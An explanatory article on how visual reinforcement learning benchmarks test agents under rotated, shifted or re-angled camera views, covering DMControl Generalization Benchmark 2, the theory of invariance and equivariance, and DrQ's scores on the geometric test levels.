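# Testing visual reinforcement learning under unseen geometric transformations: how the benchmarks are built and what they measure

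## Learning control from images, and testing it in a changed view

Visual reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a controller, called an agent, from camera images and rewards. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, which is a number rating the result, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers mostly work in physics simulators, where both the robot and the camera are virtual. An agent that controls its robot almost perfectly in the training view often fails when the image is rotated or shifted sideways, or the camera is moved. Several benchmarks measure this failure by training agents in one view and testing them in altered ones.

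### One task: Walker Walk

Walker Walk is a task from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems that Tassa, Doron and colleagues released in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018). A two-legged figure moves in a vertical plane. At every step, the agent sends six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the joint torques, and the simulator returns a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on how upright the torso is, its height relative to a minimum, and the figure's forward speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return, which is the sum of the episode's rewards, is at most 1,000.

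The simulator stores the walker's state as a vector of positions and velocities, and an observation function maps that state to what the agent receives. By default, the agent receives 24 numbers, from which it can recover the state. In the visual version of the task, the observation function instead uses a virtual camera to render the scene as a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. A single image does not show how fast a leg is swinging, so agents usually receive the three most recent frames stacked together, a total of 63,504 numbers. The physics, actions and reward do not change, and the simulator still computes the reward from the state, not the image.

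At first, basic agents made little progress when they learned from images instead of state readings, because reward alone gave too little information to train an image-processing network. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) trained an agent on images from twelve Control Suite tasks and also required it to reconstruct each image from a compressed code. This extra training target brought its performance close to that of agents that read the state directly. Later agents did as well or better with simple alterations to the training images.

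Most agents in this field use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it maps images to torques. The critic, written $Q$, estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ given observation $o$. Both networks receive the images through a shared encoder, a convolutional network that compresses the stacked frames into a short vector. The agent stores its past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it.

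Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, write the critic's target as

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(o_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received, $a_{t+1}$ is the action the policy would take next, and $\gamma$ (0.99 in their experiments) discounts later rewards. Training moves $Q(o_t, a_t)$ towards $y_t$, and it moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. Only the critic's error updates the encoder. The actor therefore has to work with whatever features the critic's training has produced, and if those features change when the image rotates, the actor receives inputs it never trained on.

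### The two base suites

Besides the walker, the Control Suite has a cheetah that runs, a cart that swings up a pole, a finger that spins a hinged body and a cup that catches a ball on a string. These locomotion and simple control tasks are no longer hard to learn in the ordinary view. *V-Simba* (2026) still calls the suite a standard benchmark but leaves out its easy group for lack of difficulty, and Almuzairee and colleagues class Walker Walk as easy. This is useful for testing visual robustness, because if an agent scores above 900 in the training view, a sharp drop in an altered view cannot come from a failure to learn the task.

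*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) has 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm at a table, such as opening a door, closing a drawer or pushing a puck to a goal. Each action has four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for the force of its fingers. The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), an updated release of the suite, still uses this score.

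Yu and colleagues built Meta-World to study agents that learn many tasks at once or pick up new ones quickly. Its standard observation is a vector of 39 numbers, rather than an image, that includes the positions of the gripper, objects and goal. Its splits hold out goal positions or whole tasks, not views, so testing visual robustness there requires adding the camera and the altered views. Almuzairee and colleagues did so for five of the tasks, using a camera placement from earlier work and the same stack of three 84 by 84 frames.

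### Why one camera invites overfitting

Tassa and colleagues started every episode from a different state so that agents could not memorise a fixed sequence of movements. They did not vary appearance, and had no reason to, because their default observations were not images. All models share one set of colours and textures, and the default camera shows each task from a fixed angle, so an agent that learns from these images sees many body poses from only one view.

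In that view the ground is always level, and the walker always appears at about the same size. A network can infer the torso's lean from its angle to the image border, and its height from the row of pixels where it appears. These cues are correct in every training image, so training does not reward the agent for learning anything more general. Rotating the image by 30 degrees makes an upright walker look as if it is falling, and an agent that relies on these cues will try to correct a fall that is not happening.

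*Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) uses the term observational overfitting for dependence on features that just happen to correlate with high reward. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) reports a clear case. Its baseline agents tended to rely on things like shadows, which can be missing from the test images. The pixel row is a subtler case because it does indicate the walker's height, but only for one camera.

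The way these agents gather data makes the problem worse. A vision model for photographs trains on a large fixed collection with many viewpoints, while a reinforcement learning agent trains on its own replay buffer, and Almuzairee and colleagues point out that such data sets are often small and not very diverse. More training in the same environment adds new poses to the buffer but no new viewpoints.

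### What the tests change, and what they hold fixed

The training distribution is the set of environments in which the agent learns, which in this field is usually a single environment. The test distribution is the range of altered environments in which researchers score the trained agent, plus a rule for sampling from that range. Testing is zero-shot if the agent does no further learning or adaptation in the altered environments.

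A clean test changes only the observation function. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) defines visual generalisation this way, with the images changing while the states, dynamics and reward function stay the same. Any loss of return must then come from the changed images, not from a heavier walker or a more slippery floor.

Grigsby and Qi turn the loss into a single number, the generalisation error:

$$E_G = \frac{\text{training return} - \text{mean test return}}{\text{training return}}$$

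Grigsby and Qi trained agents on the ordinary Control Suite and tested them in 100 randomly altered visual versions of each task, with three starting positions in each. On Walker Walk, their best agent's return fell from 919 to 28, a drop of 97 percent. Two other methods started lower, at 644 and 623, and both fell to 25. The alterations combined new floor textures, landscape photographs, body colours, lighting and small camera movements, so the 97 percent drop doesn't isolate the effect of moving the camera. When Grigsby and Qi varied the factors separately, the agents coped with subtle changes of camera and lighting but did much worse with new textures and scenery. However, they deliberately kept the camera movements small enough not to hide anything the task required.

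Almuzairee and colleagues sort such changes into two kinds. Photometric transformations change only the colour or lighting of an image, while geometric transformations, such as rotations and shifts, change only where things appear in it. Moving the camera also counts as a geometric change, although it can reveal surfaces that the original image did not show.

The same two kinds of change are also used in training, as augmentation, where the programmer alters stored images so that the agent learns from changed copies. Hansen and Wang distinguish weak from strong augmentation. Weak augmentation can speed up learning but does little for generalisation, while strong augmentation helps generalisation but slows learning. Their weak version renders each frame at 100 by 100 pixels and crops it to a random window of 84 by 84. One of their strong versions blends the frame in equal parts with an unrelated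 photograph.

Hansen and Wang call their randomly cropped images "non-augmented", and Almuzairee and colleagues count images with small random shifts as unaugmented. Nearly every agent in this literature has therefore trained on small geometric changes, including agents reported as having no augmentation. The small shifts make the pixel row a less exact guide to height, but the ground stays level and the walker stays the same size.

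### From colours to cameras

Hansen and Wang released the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB) in 2020 along with their training method, SODA, and later benchmarks followed its design. Agents train in one fixed environment and then face four test levels. The table gives mean returns on Walker Walk over five training runs for SODA and RAD, an agent that uses only random cropping.

| Level | What changes | RAD | SODA |
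| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| color_easy | colours of background, floor and walker | 636 | 811 |
| color_hard | the same, at the harder setting | 400 | 692 |
| video_easy | a natural video replaces the sky | 606 | 768 |
| video_hard | a natural video replaces the whole background | 56 | 381 |

All four levels are photometric. Even at video_hard, where a video hides the floor, the walker keeps the same position, size and angle in the image. An agent that infers height from a pixel row can therefore keep doing so at every level. Hansen and Wang varied the camera in a separate robot-arm experiment, but they also varied lighting and texture, so those scores do not isolate the camera's effect.

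Camera pose became a standard part of testing in 2021 with the Distracting Control Suite, which varies it alongside colours and backgrounds. In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected that the field was treating DMControl-GB as something of a "golden standard" and risked tuning its methods to that benchmark. Their own suite ranges from locomotion to driving and includes changes of camera view. In 2024 Almuzairee and colleagues released DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2, which adds test sets with rotated and shifted images. They argued that earlier methods had largely failed under geometric change without anyone noticing, because the existing tests were mostly photometric. Their results for DrQ, an agent trained with only small random shifts, support this. On the easy levels of Walker Walk, it scored 582 with changed colours, 390 with video backgrounds, 232 with rotated images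 and 63 with shifted ones.

Researchers still use the older tests alongside the newer ones. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) reports results on the color_hard and video_hard levels from 2020. Its method scores 920 on Walker Walk at video_hard, which leaves little room for improvement on that task. The same table lists SODA at 175, less than half of the 381 that Hansen and Wang reported for the same task and level, so scores can't safely be compared across papers even on the oldest benchmark. *StarWM* (2026) reuses the video_hard clips as backgrounds in its tests.

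Papers that use the newer suites often use only their photometric tests. *From Observations to Events* (2026) evaluates on DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2, but the test environments it lists are the colour levels, the video levels and their combinations. They leave out the rotations and shifts that the new version was made to add. *TaskSense* (2026) uses the Distracting Control Suite for its moving natural-image backgrounds. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) uses that suite's camera changes together with its colours and backgrounds, but its agents also meet distractors during training, so its results do not measure zero-shot generalization from training in one clean view.

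In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) follow the RL-ViGen protocol with seven kinds of change. They report that most earlier work used only background colour and background video. Six of the seven changes are photometric, and the seventh moves the camera's point of focus by a small random offset without changing its orientation. They also ran an extra test with rotated cameras, on agents that had not trained with rotated views. Every method's performance dropped sharply, including that of their own, which had the best average over the original seven changes.

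## What a geometric transformation does to the control problem

Rotating the picture does nothing to the walker; only the observation function changes. In training it turns the simulator's state $s$ into the image $o = O(s)$. In a geometric test the agent receives

$$o' = T(O(s)),$$

where $T$ rotates, shifts or zooms the finished image. (For an agent that stacks three frames, $s$ stands for the last three simulator states, and $T$ acts on each frame.)

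So the transformation can affect the return only by changing which action the agent takes in each state. *KAGE-Bench* proves this as a theorem. Combining the image policy $\pi$ with the altered observation function gives a controller that acts on the state directly:

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid T(O(s))).$$

The return of $\pi$ in the altered view equals the return of $\pi_T$, the policy that applies $\pi$ to the transformed image, in the original control problem. A walker policy's score under rotation is therefore the score of a different, usually worse, controller on the original task. For example, turning the image by 30 degrees can have the same effect as giving a state-based controller a measurement of the walker's lean that is off by 30 degrees.

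### When a policy with the original score exists

Suppose some function $U$ undoes the transformation, so that $U(T(o)) = o$ for every image $o$ from the training view. Let $\pi'(o') = \pi(U(o'))$ be a new policy. In any state $s$, $\pi'$ receives $T(O(s))$, recovers $O(s)$ and takes the action that $\pi$ would have taken, so it earns the original return. Since that return is still achievable, any drop in the trained agent's score comes from how its policy responds to the transformed images.

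$U$ has to work from the image alone. If the test draws a rotation angle from a range, the same $U$ must recover the original image for every angle in that range, and for zero degrees too if the agent is to keep its training score. This is often possible because the floor line shows the angle, as do the black wedges if the software fills the empty corners with black. The agent can also act well without recovering the whole image, as long as some action is good in both states whenever two states produce the same test image.

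However, an agent trained only on upright images has no data that favour $\pi'$ over the many other policies that agree with $\pi$ on those images. Saying that the agent failed therefore means only that a better policy existed, not that the agent could have learned it from its training.

### Lost pixels

Most rotations and all shifts push part of the image out of the frame. Take a shift of 16 pixels on both axes of an 84 by 84 image. What remains is a square with sides of $84 - 16 = 68$ pixels, so the lost share is

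$$1 - \left(\frac{68}{84}\right)^2 = 1 - \frac{4624}{7056} \approx 34\%.$$

For a rotation by 45 degrees, give the frame sides of length 1. Each corner of the image is $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.707$ from the centre. After the turn it points straight at an edge of the frame, which is only 0.5 from the centre, so it sticks out by $h \approx 0.207$. The frame cuts off a right-angled triangle of height $h$ and area $h^2$ at each corner, and the four together make

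$$4h^2 = 4\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}-1}{2}\right)^2 \approx 17\%.$$

For any angle $\theta$ from 0 to 90 degrees, the share of the image lost is $1 - 2/(1 + \sin\theta + \cos\theta)$. It rises to 7 percent at 10 degrees and 15 percent at 30, and falls back to zero at 90, where the square fits its frame again. Rotations by other angles also blur the image slightly, because the new pixels fall between the old ones.

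The area removed from the image is a poor measure of how much useful information the agent loses. Rotation cuts off the four corners, which mostly show floor and sky, while a shift removes a strip along two sides that may contain a foot or the whole cart. Stacking frames doesn't help if every frame is missing the same strip, but a longer memory might if the missing part was visible earlier.

The usual justification for small random shifts in training rests on the same point. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced the DrQ agent, calls a transformation $f$ with random parameters $\nu$ "optimality invariant" if it preserves the value of every action:

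$$Q(s, a) = Q(f(s, \nu), a).$$

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a transformation is harmless only if the transformed image still contains the entire state. A shift of four pixels on both axes discards 9 percent of the frame, so it is harmless only if nothing in that 9 percent matters. Whether a 16-pixel shift is harmless depends on the task and on where its camera points.

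### Collisions

A transformation that loses no information can still make the task impossible for a single policy that must handle both plain and transformed images. Suppose the transformed image of state $s_1$ is identical to the plain image of state $s_2$, and the two states need different actions. A policy that acts on that image alone must act the same way in both states, so it is wrong in at least one.

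Cartpole, the Control Suite task in which a sliding cart must swing up a hinged pole and balance it, gives a clean example. Draw only a symmetrical cart, on a rail through the middle of the frame, and its pole. Let $x$ be the cart's position to the right of centre and $\varphi$ the pole's clockwise angle from upright, with dots for velocities. Turning the image by 180 degrees sends every point $(u,v)$ to $(-u,-v)$, so the picture of one state becomes the picture of another:

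$$(x,\ \varphi,\ \dot{x},\ \dot{\varphi}) \;\longrightarrow\; (-x,\ \varphi + 180^\circ,\ -\dot{x},\ \dot{\varphi}).$$

When a pole stands upright and motionless above a centred cart, the right force is zero. If the image is turned upside down, it shows a pole hanging motionless. In that state, zero force would leave the pole hanging for the whole episode.

Now suppose the pole leans 5 degrees to the right, still at rest, so the cart has to accelerate right to get back under it. The turned image looks like a pole hanging 5 degrees to the left of straight down, about to swing back to the right. If the pole were really hanging there, the cart would have to accelerate left, against the motion of the tip, to swing it higher. The same image can therefore require opposite forces, depending on which state produced it.

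A 180-degree turn is reversible, so a policy that received only turned images could turn them back without losing information. The collision arises because one policy has to handle both turned and unturned images, and nothing in this bare picture shows which kind it is.

Real cartpole images also contain a checkered floor and random stars in the background, as Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) point out for the Control Suite tasks in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. A floor at the top of the image shows that the image has been turned, and so does a rail that runs above or below the middle of the frame. The stars reveal the turn only if their pattern stays the same across episodes.

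Movement is another cue, because gravity now seems to pull up the screen. A leaning pole falls away from the vertical, while a hanging one swings back towards it. The difference is nearly invisible over three frames. For a uniform one-metre pole on a stationary cart, with frames 0.04 seconds apart, the acceleration moves the tip by about two millimetres, far less than a pixel in an 84-pixel frame that spans a few metres. After half a second, a leaning pole that started 5 degrees from the vertical has fallen to about 17 degrees, while a hanging pole that started at the same angle has swung through the vertical to about 2 degrees on the other side. An agent with a longer memory could therefore tell the two views apart when a three-frame agent can't.

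*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound on the error that collisions cause in networks whose architecture forces them to treat transformed inputs alike. Its simplest case is digits rotated by 180 degrees. The constraint is correct for a 0, which stays a 0, and incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. For a 4 it is "extrinsic", because an upside-down 4 never occurs in the data. A network that must give 6 and 9 the same label does best by choosing the more common one, and its error is at least the probability of the other. If two colliding inputs have probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, the error is at least 0.3. An image policy that encounters a collision has the same minimum error even without a built-in constraint, because its two inputs are identical. The bound applies to the rate of wrong answers and does not convert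 into lost return, since one wrong push may be harmless or may make the system lose balance permanently.

The theory predicts at most 90 percent accuracy on printed digits for a network that gives the same answer under quarter turns and mirror flips. The network reached 92.5 percent, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because a rotated 9 doesn't exactly match a 6 in some fonts. In a second test, a simulated robot had to push a red cube left and a yellow triangle right. A policy built to mirror its action whenever the scene is mirrored can succeed at most half the time, because it cannot distinguish left from right. Shading the two sides of the workspace in different greys removed that limit, but the policy still succeeded only 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent for an ordinary convolutional network. A visible cue makes a solution possible, but the agent still has to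 learn to use it, and an agent trained only on upright cartpole images never needed the floor to work out which way was up.

A transformation that conflicts less severely with the task can still disrupt training. In *KAGE-Bench*, agents run and jump through a two-dimensional platform game. An agent trained on randomly cropped and enlarged images never learned the hardest configurations, but the same algorithm learned them when coloured patches covered parts of the images instead. The proposed explanation is that cropping disturbs the screen positions an agent needs to judge the distance to a cliff or time a jump. DrQ and two other methods also failed, but they use different learning algorithms, so their failures are weaker evidence about cropping.

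### Warping the image, moving the camera, moving the world

Researchers use "geometric shift" for three changes that pose different problems.

| Change | In the formal picture | Right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image warp: rotate or shift the finished image | $O$ becomes $T \circ O$ | $a$, as before |
| Camera move: render the scene from elsewhere | $O$ becomes a new function $O'$ | $a$, as before |
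| World move: turn or shift the objects | $s$ becomes $gs$, $O$ stays the same | $ga$, which may differ from $a$ |

An image warp moves pixels by a rule that ignores what they depict. A camera move can't do this, because the displacement depends on depth. In a simple pinhole camera with focal length $f$ (in pixels), a point at sideways position $X$ and depth $Z$ appears at $u = fX/Z$. Moving the camera to the right by $d$ gives

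$$u' = \frac{f(X-d)}{Z} = u - \frac{fd}{Z}.$$

With $f = 100$ and a move of 10 centimetres, a point one metre away shifts by 10 pixels and a point four metres away by 2.5. No fixed rearrangement of pixels reproduces this effect, called parallax. A camera move can also hide some surfaces and reveal others, because near objects cover different parts of the background (occlusion), and moving closer enlarges near objects more than distant ones (perspective). The theorem from KAGE-Bench still holds, because it allows any change of observation function, but there may be no $T$ to undo. The agent can then act well only if the new image still contains enough information to choose a good action.

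Moving the camera sometimes has nearly the same effect as transforming the image. Rolling the camera about its line of sight rotates the image, but the corners show real scenery instead of filler. The walker moves in a single vertical plane, so its body parts lie at similar depths, and a small sideways camera move shifts the body much as an image shift would, although the background shifts by a different amount. Image warps approximate camera moves much less well when the scene is a cluttered table with a robot arm reaching towards the camera.

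The right action stays the same in both cases because it is defined relative to the robot, as joint torques for the walker and as gripper movements along fixed axes for an arm. If a command meant "move left on the screen", rolling the camera would change which command was right. The policy still has to relate the image to the robot's axes, so it must infer the camera's viewpoint, at least implicitly.

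Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, studied where policies get this knowledge. They used imitation learning, which copies demonstrations instead of learning from reward, and trained and tested with many camera positions. Randomising the robot's place on the table and the table's place on the floor made a standard policy, ACT, do worse on all six simulated tasks, because the background reveals the camera's position when both are fixed. When Jiang and colleagues gave ACT the geometry directly, as the line of sight through each pixel, its success on a lifting task rose from 33.6 to 60.6 percent. Such input gives a policy the information $U$ would otherwise have to infer.

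A test that moves objects relative to the robot changes which states the agent encounters, rather than how it observes them. Rotating everything, including the robot and gravity, would be equivalent to moving the camera the opposite way. *Understanding When Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (Corrado and Hanna, 2024) gives an example from navigation on a flat plane. Rotating the agent and its goal together, and rotating the movement to match, produces a step that could have happened in the simulator. Visual augmentation, by contrast, tends to produce images that the simulator would never render.

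### Same action or transformed action

For image warps the requirement on the policy is invariance:

$$\pi(T(o)) = \pi(o).$$

Almuzairee and colleagues build on the same premise when they train the critic to give plain and augmented images the same value. The action must stay the same, but the features inside the network may change. They show that rotating an image changes the output of a convolutional encoder, whereas changing its colours need not. The actor then has to learn to output the same torques from different features.

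Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding How to Reduce Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, put more weight on the features. If the encodings of plain and altered images never differ by more than $\varrho$, one term in their bound on the lost return is a constant times

$$\varrho\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\,T+1}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is here the episode length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, the fraction is about 100. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the loss can only be small if $\varrho$ is small, but an upper bound does not establish that. A large $\varrho$ removes the guarantee and nothing more, since a policy can map two distant encodings to the same action. Their experiments changed only backgrounds, where matching encodings is a realistic aim. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) asks for less in the case of camera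 moves. It enforces invariance on a compact code for how the robot and objects move, and leaves the features of the whole scene free to vary.

For a world move the requirement is often equivariance, where the action changes in step with the state. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, write the general condition with one transformation $L_g$ for the input and another, $K_g$, for the output:

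$$\pi(L_g[s]) = K_g[\pi(s)].$$

Invariance is the special case in which $K_g$ is the identity. The condition makes sense only if the control problem has the symmetry, meaning that transforming state and action together leaves the reward and transition probabilities unchanged. Cartpole has a mirror symmetry, because reversing the sign of all four state variables turns a pole falling right into one falling left, and the correct force reverses too. Some transformations of the world are not symmetries. For example, tilting the walker's floor by 30 degrees while gravity stays vertical changes the control problem, because the walker now has to climb a slope.

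van der Pol and colleagues built such symmetries into network weights and found faster learning on cartpole, a grid world and the video game Pong. That is a result about learning speed, with no altered test environment.

Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, did run such a test. SO(2) is the group of rotations in a plane, and their simulated robot arm works from a depth image taken from directly above. Rotating the objects on the table therefore rotates the image. An action sets the gripper's opening, its horizontal and vertical movement and its turn, and only the horizontal movement rotates with the scene. They prove that if rewards and dynamics have this symmetry, the best values and the best policy satisfy

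$$Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(gs, ga), \qquad \pi^*(gs) = g\,\pi^*(s).$$

The proof defines a second value function, $\bar{Q}(s,a) = Q^*(gs,ga)$. By symmetry, $\bar{Q}$ solves the same Bellman equation as $Q^*$, the equation that relates each value to the next reward and the values after it. That equation has only one solution, so the two functions are equal. Therefore, if an action is best in a state, the rotated action is best in the rotated state.

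Wang and colleagues kept each object, such as a drawer, in the same orientation throughout training and randomized its orientation in testing. They turned off rotation augmentation so that no agent could learn other orientations from rotated copies of the training data. Over four runs, their equivariant agent coped with the new orientations, but none of the baselines did.

A policy that scores well on this test rotates its movements with the objects. A policy with perfect invariance to image rotation would fail, because it would keep pulling in the drawer's original direction. The equivariant network had the correct response built into its architecture. Its success confirms that the assumed symmetry fits the task, but is little evidence of whether an ordinary agent could learn that symmetry or how any agent would handle a rotated camera.

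The match between rotating the objects and rotating the image also depends on the camera being overhead. In the work on latent symmetry, Wang and colleagues lowered the camera angle from 90 degrees (directly overhead) to 15. Their equivariant agent got worse as the angle fell, especially between 30 and 15 degrees, while an ordinary convolutional agent mostly held steady. They trained a separate agent at each angle, so this experiment too measures how well a built-in symmetry suits a view, not how well an agent transfers between views.

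One telling experiment tested an equivariant agent, designed for transformations that move the scene itself, on transformations of the image alone. At every step, the environment randomly mirrored the image horizontally, vertically, both ways or not at all, while the correct action stayed the same. The equivariant agent barely learned, because its architecture mirrored the action whenever the image was mirrored. The convolutional agent still learned a useful policy, probably because the slanted view of the scene showed which way the image had been flipped.

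## Test sets that rotate and shift the image

In DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2, the simulator renders the usual view, then software rotates or shifts the image. Almuzairee and colleagues built the benchmark to stress-test SADA, their own training method. They also ran a plain DrQ agent, whose scores measure how well an agent performs on these levels when it has never trained on large rotations or shifts.

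### From training run to score

The benchmark uses six Control Suite tasks: Walker Walk, Walker Stand (the same figure, which only has to stay upright), Cheetah Run, Finger Spin, Cartpole Swingup and Cup Catch. Each task has twelve test levels. Six are geometric: rotation, shift, and the two together, each in an easy and a hard version. The other six follow the same pattern with colours and videos. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen built the new levels on top of the 2020 benchmark, according to their code release, *DMControl Generalization Benchmark 2*. The new benchmark keeps the 2020 benchmark's four photometric levels under their old names.

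An agent first trains in the unaltered environment for 1,000 episodes, or a million simulator steps. It holds each action for two steps, so it makes 500 decisions per episode. Learning then stops, and the agent runs 100 episodes on every level. Almuzairee and colleagues repeat this with five seeds (independent training runs of the same method) and report the mean return and its standard deviation. For one method, this comes to 30 training runs, which take 30 million simulator steps, and 36,000 test episodes, which take 36 million.

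The code can also score an agent on the test levels during training, and the paper plots these scores as curves. The curves show when robustness appears or fades, but a researcher who tunes settings against them is using the test levels as a validation set. Almuzairee and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for all tasks, which leaves less room for such tuning.

### What the published description leaves open

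The paper does not give the size of the test transformations. Its settings table lists a maximum shift of 16 by 16 pixels and a maximum rotation of 180 degrees, but only for the training augmentations. Almuzairee's doctoral dissertation, *Democratizing Visual Robot Learning* (2026), reprints the same settings without adding test ranges.

Readers have to check the source code for four remaining details that affect what a score means: the range of angles, the range of pixel shifts, how the software fills the empty borders, and whether it picks a new transformation for each episode or each frame.

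Take the range of angles. DrQ scores 232 on Walker Walk at the easy rotation level. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the angle varies between episodes and that an agent earns 900 in the quarter of episodes with the smallest angles and 10 in the rest. Its mean is

$$0.25 \times 900 + 0.75 \times 10 = 232.5.$$

An agent that performs poorly at every angle, with a return of 232, gets practically the same score. The first agent is robust up to some angle and the second is not robust at all. A plot of return against angle would show this difference, but the mean does not.

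How often the rotation or shift is redrawn matters because DrQ estimates speed from three stacked frames. With one draw per episode (a static setting), all three frames have the same rotation or shift, so the movement between them stays coherent. With a new draw for every frame (a dynamic setting), a walker standing still appears to jump around. A low score could then reflect scrambled motion as much as an unfamiliar viewpoint.

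The empty strip that a shift leaves along one or two sides of the image is a possible confound too. DrQ, which trains with small shifts, fills the strip by repeating the edge pixels. If a test fills it with black instead, the agent faces both a displaced scene and a black bar it has never seen. Painting the same bar over an unshifted image would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the bar.

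### The plain agent's scores

The table gives DrQ's mean returns on the geometric levels. The bottom row averages the six tasks.

| Task | Rotate easy | Rotate hard | Shift easy | Shift hard | Both easy | Both hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker Walk | 232 | 133 | 63 | 36 | 43 | 34 |
| Walker Stand | 408 | 268 | 299 | 161 | 196 | 147 |
| Cheetah Run | 89 | 46 | 35 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
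| Finger Spin | 116 | 59 | 287 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 228 | 178 | 274 | 206 | 139 | 111 |
| Cup Catch | 409 | 277 | 884 | 676 | 353 | 189 |
| Mean | 247 | 160 | 307 | 182 | 124 | 81 |

The easy and hard labels order the levels correctly for this agent. Its return is lower on the hard version than on the easy one in all 18 comparisons, and on every task it is lower under rotation and shifts combined than under either alone at the same difficulty. Combining them can bring the return close to zero. On Finger Spin, the agent scores 116 under easy rotation and 287 under easy shifts, but 2 under both.

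The easy and hard labels aren't comparable between geometric and photometric levels, because a mild rotation and a mild recolouring have no common scale. DrQ averages 184 on the geometric levels and 322 on the photometric ones, which suggests that geometry is harder, but the size of that gap depends on how strong the designers made each level. Most of it comes from the easy levels, where DrQ averages 226 on geometric changes and 462 on photometric ones. On the hard levels the averages are 141 and 182, and DrQ's mean on the photometric level video_hard is only 72, lower than on any geometric level.

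The same problem affects the comparison of rotations with shifts. In the bottom row, rotation looks more damaging at both difficulties. Without Cup Catch, one of the six tasks, the order reverses, because the shift means fall to 192 (easy) and 83 (hard) while the rotation means fall only to 215 and 137.

Noise between training runs does not explain the difference between Cup Catch and Finger Spin. At the hard shift level, Cup Catch has a mean of 676 with a standard deviation of 91 across seeds, and Finger Spin has a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 2.

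The paper plots returns in the training view but does not tabulate them, so it is harder to tell what share of its normal return DrQ keeps. Scores on color_easy, the mildest photometric level, give a rough idea of what each agent can do. DrQ scores 833 on Cup Catch, 795 on Finger Spin and 341 on Cheetah Run at that level. Its score of 11 on Cheetah Run under hard shifts is therefore a drop from a much lower starting point than on the other two tasks. On Cup Catch, it scores higher under easy shifts than on color_easy.

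### Why the tasks differ so much

Almuzairee and colleagues report scores for each task but do not explain why the scores differ, so an explanation has to start from how the tasks work.

Shifts reduce performance more than rotations do on both walker tasks and Cheetah Run, at both difficulties. This is a little surprising, because DrQ's training includes shifts of a few pixels but no rotations. The agent probably uses the pixel row as a cue to height, which a vertical shift makes misleading, whereas rotating the image about its centre hardly moves a torso that is already near the centre. But rotation also changes the apparent lean, which should hurt performance too. Without the test ranges, we can't tell whether the shifts are simply the larger disturbance.

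Results on Cup Catch and Finger Spin are at opposite extremes under hard shifts, although both tasks have two-dimensional actions and are considered easy to learn. Their rewards work differently. As Tassa and colleagues define the tasks, Cup Catch gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the ball is in the cup, and Finger Spin requires the finger to keep a hinged body rotating.

An agent with poor aim can therefore still do well at Cup Catch. It can miss repeatedly, catch the ball once and collect the reward for the rest of the episode, provided it then keeps the cup steady. If each swing had a one in ten chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of a catch within 20 swings would be

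$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Finger Spin has no such resting point because the body slows down unless the finger keeps striking it. An agent that misjudges positions can only keep it spinning through repeated lucky strikes.

A forgiving reward cannot fully explain why shifts are easier on Cup Catch, because the score falls to 277 under hard rotations and to 111 on video_hard. Another possible reason is that a shift keeps the ball in the same position relative to the cup and gravity pointing down the screen, and the agent needs little else to make a catch. A rotation makes the ball appear to hang and fall at an angle, so the agent may move the cup in the wrong direction.

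A shift also preserves the relative positions of the finger and the body it spins, which is consistent with DrQ scoring higher on Finger Spin under easy shifts than under easy rotations. But its score falls to 3 under hard shifts. SADA, which trains on shifted copies of its images, scores 802 on the same level, so the images evidently still show enough to spin the body despite the missing pixels, and DrQ has not learned to use them.

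Episode-by-episode returns would help to test this account, because the mean of 676 fits two explanations. If the Cup Catch score comes from occasional lucky catches, returns under hard shifts should vary widely, with some episodes near 1,000 and others near zero. If DrQ is insensitive to shifts on this task, nearly all episodes should earn a moderately high return.

### What warping the image leaves out

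Warping a finished image takes little work. The simulator renders the scene once, as usual, and the software then rearranges an 84 by 84 grid of pixels. Nobody has to edit the scene or find a new camera position where neither a wall nor the robot blocks the view. The same code works on all six tasks and would work on any other task with image input.

Transforming the image also gives exact control. A ten-pixel shift moves everything in the image by ten pixels in both Cup Catch and Cheetah Run. Because the physics stays the same, researchers can show an agent the original and transformed images of the same state and compare its actions directly. Almuzairee and colleagues made this comparison for SADA and an older method, SVEA, using the variance of the predicted actions.

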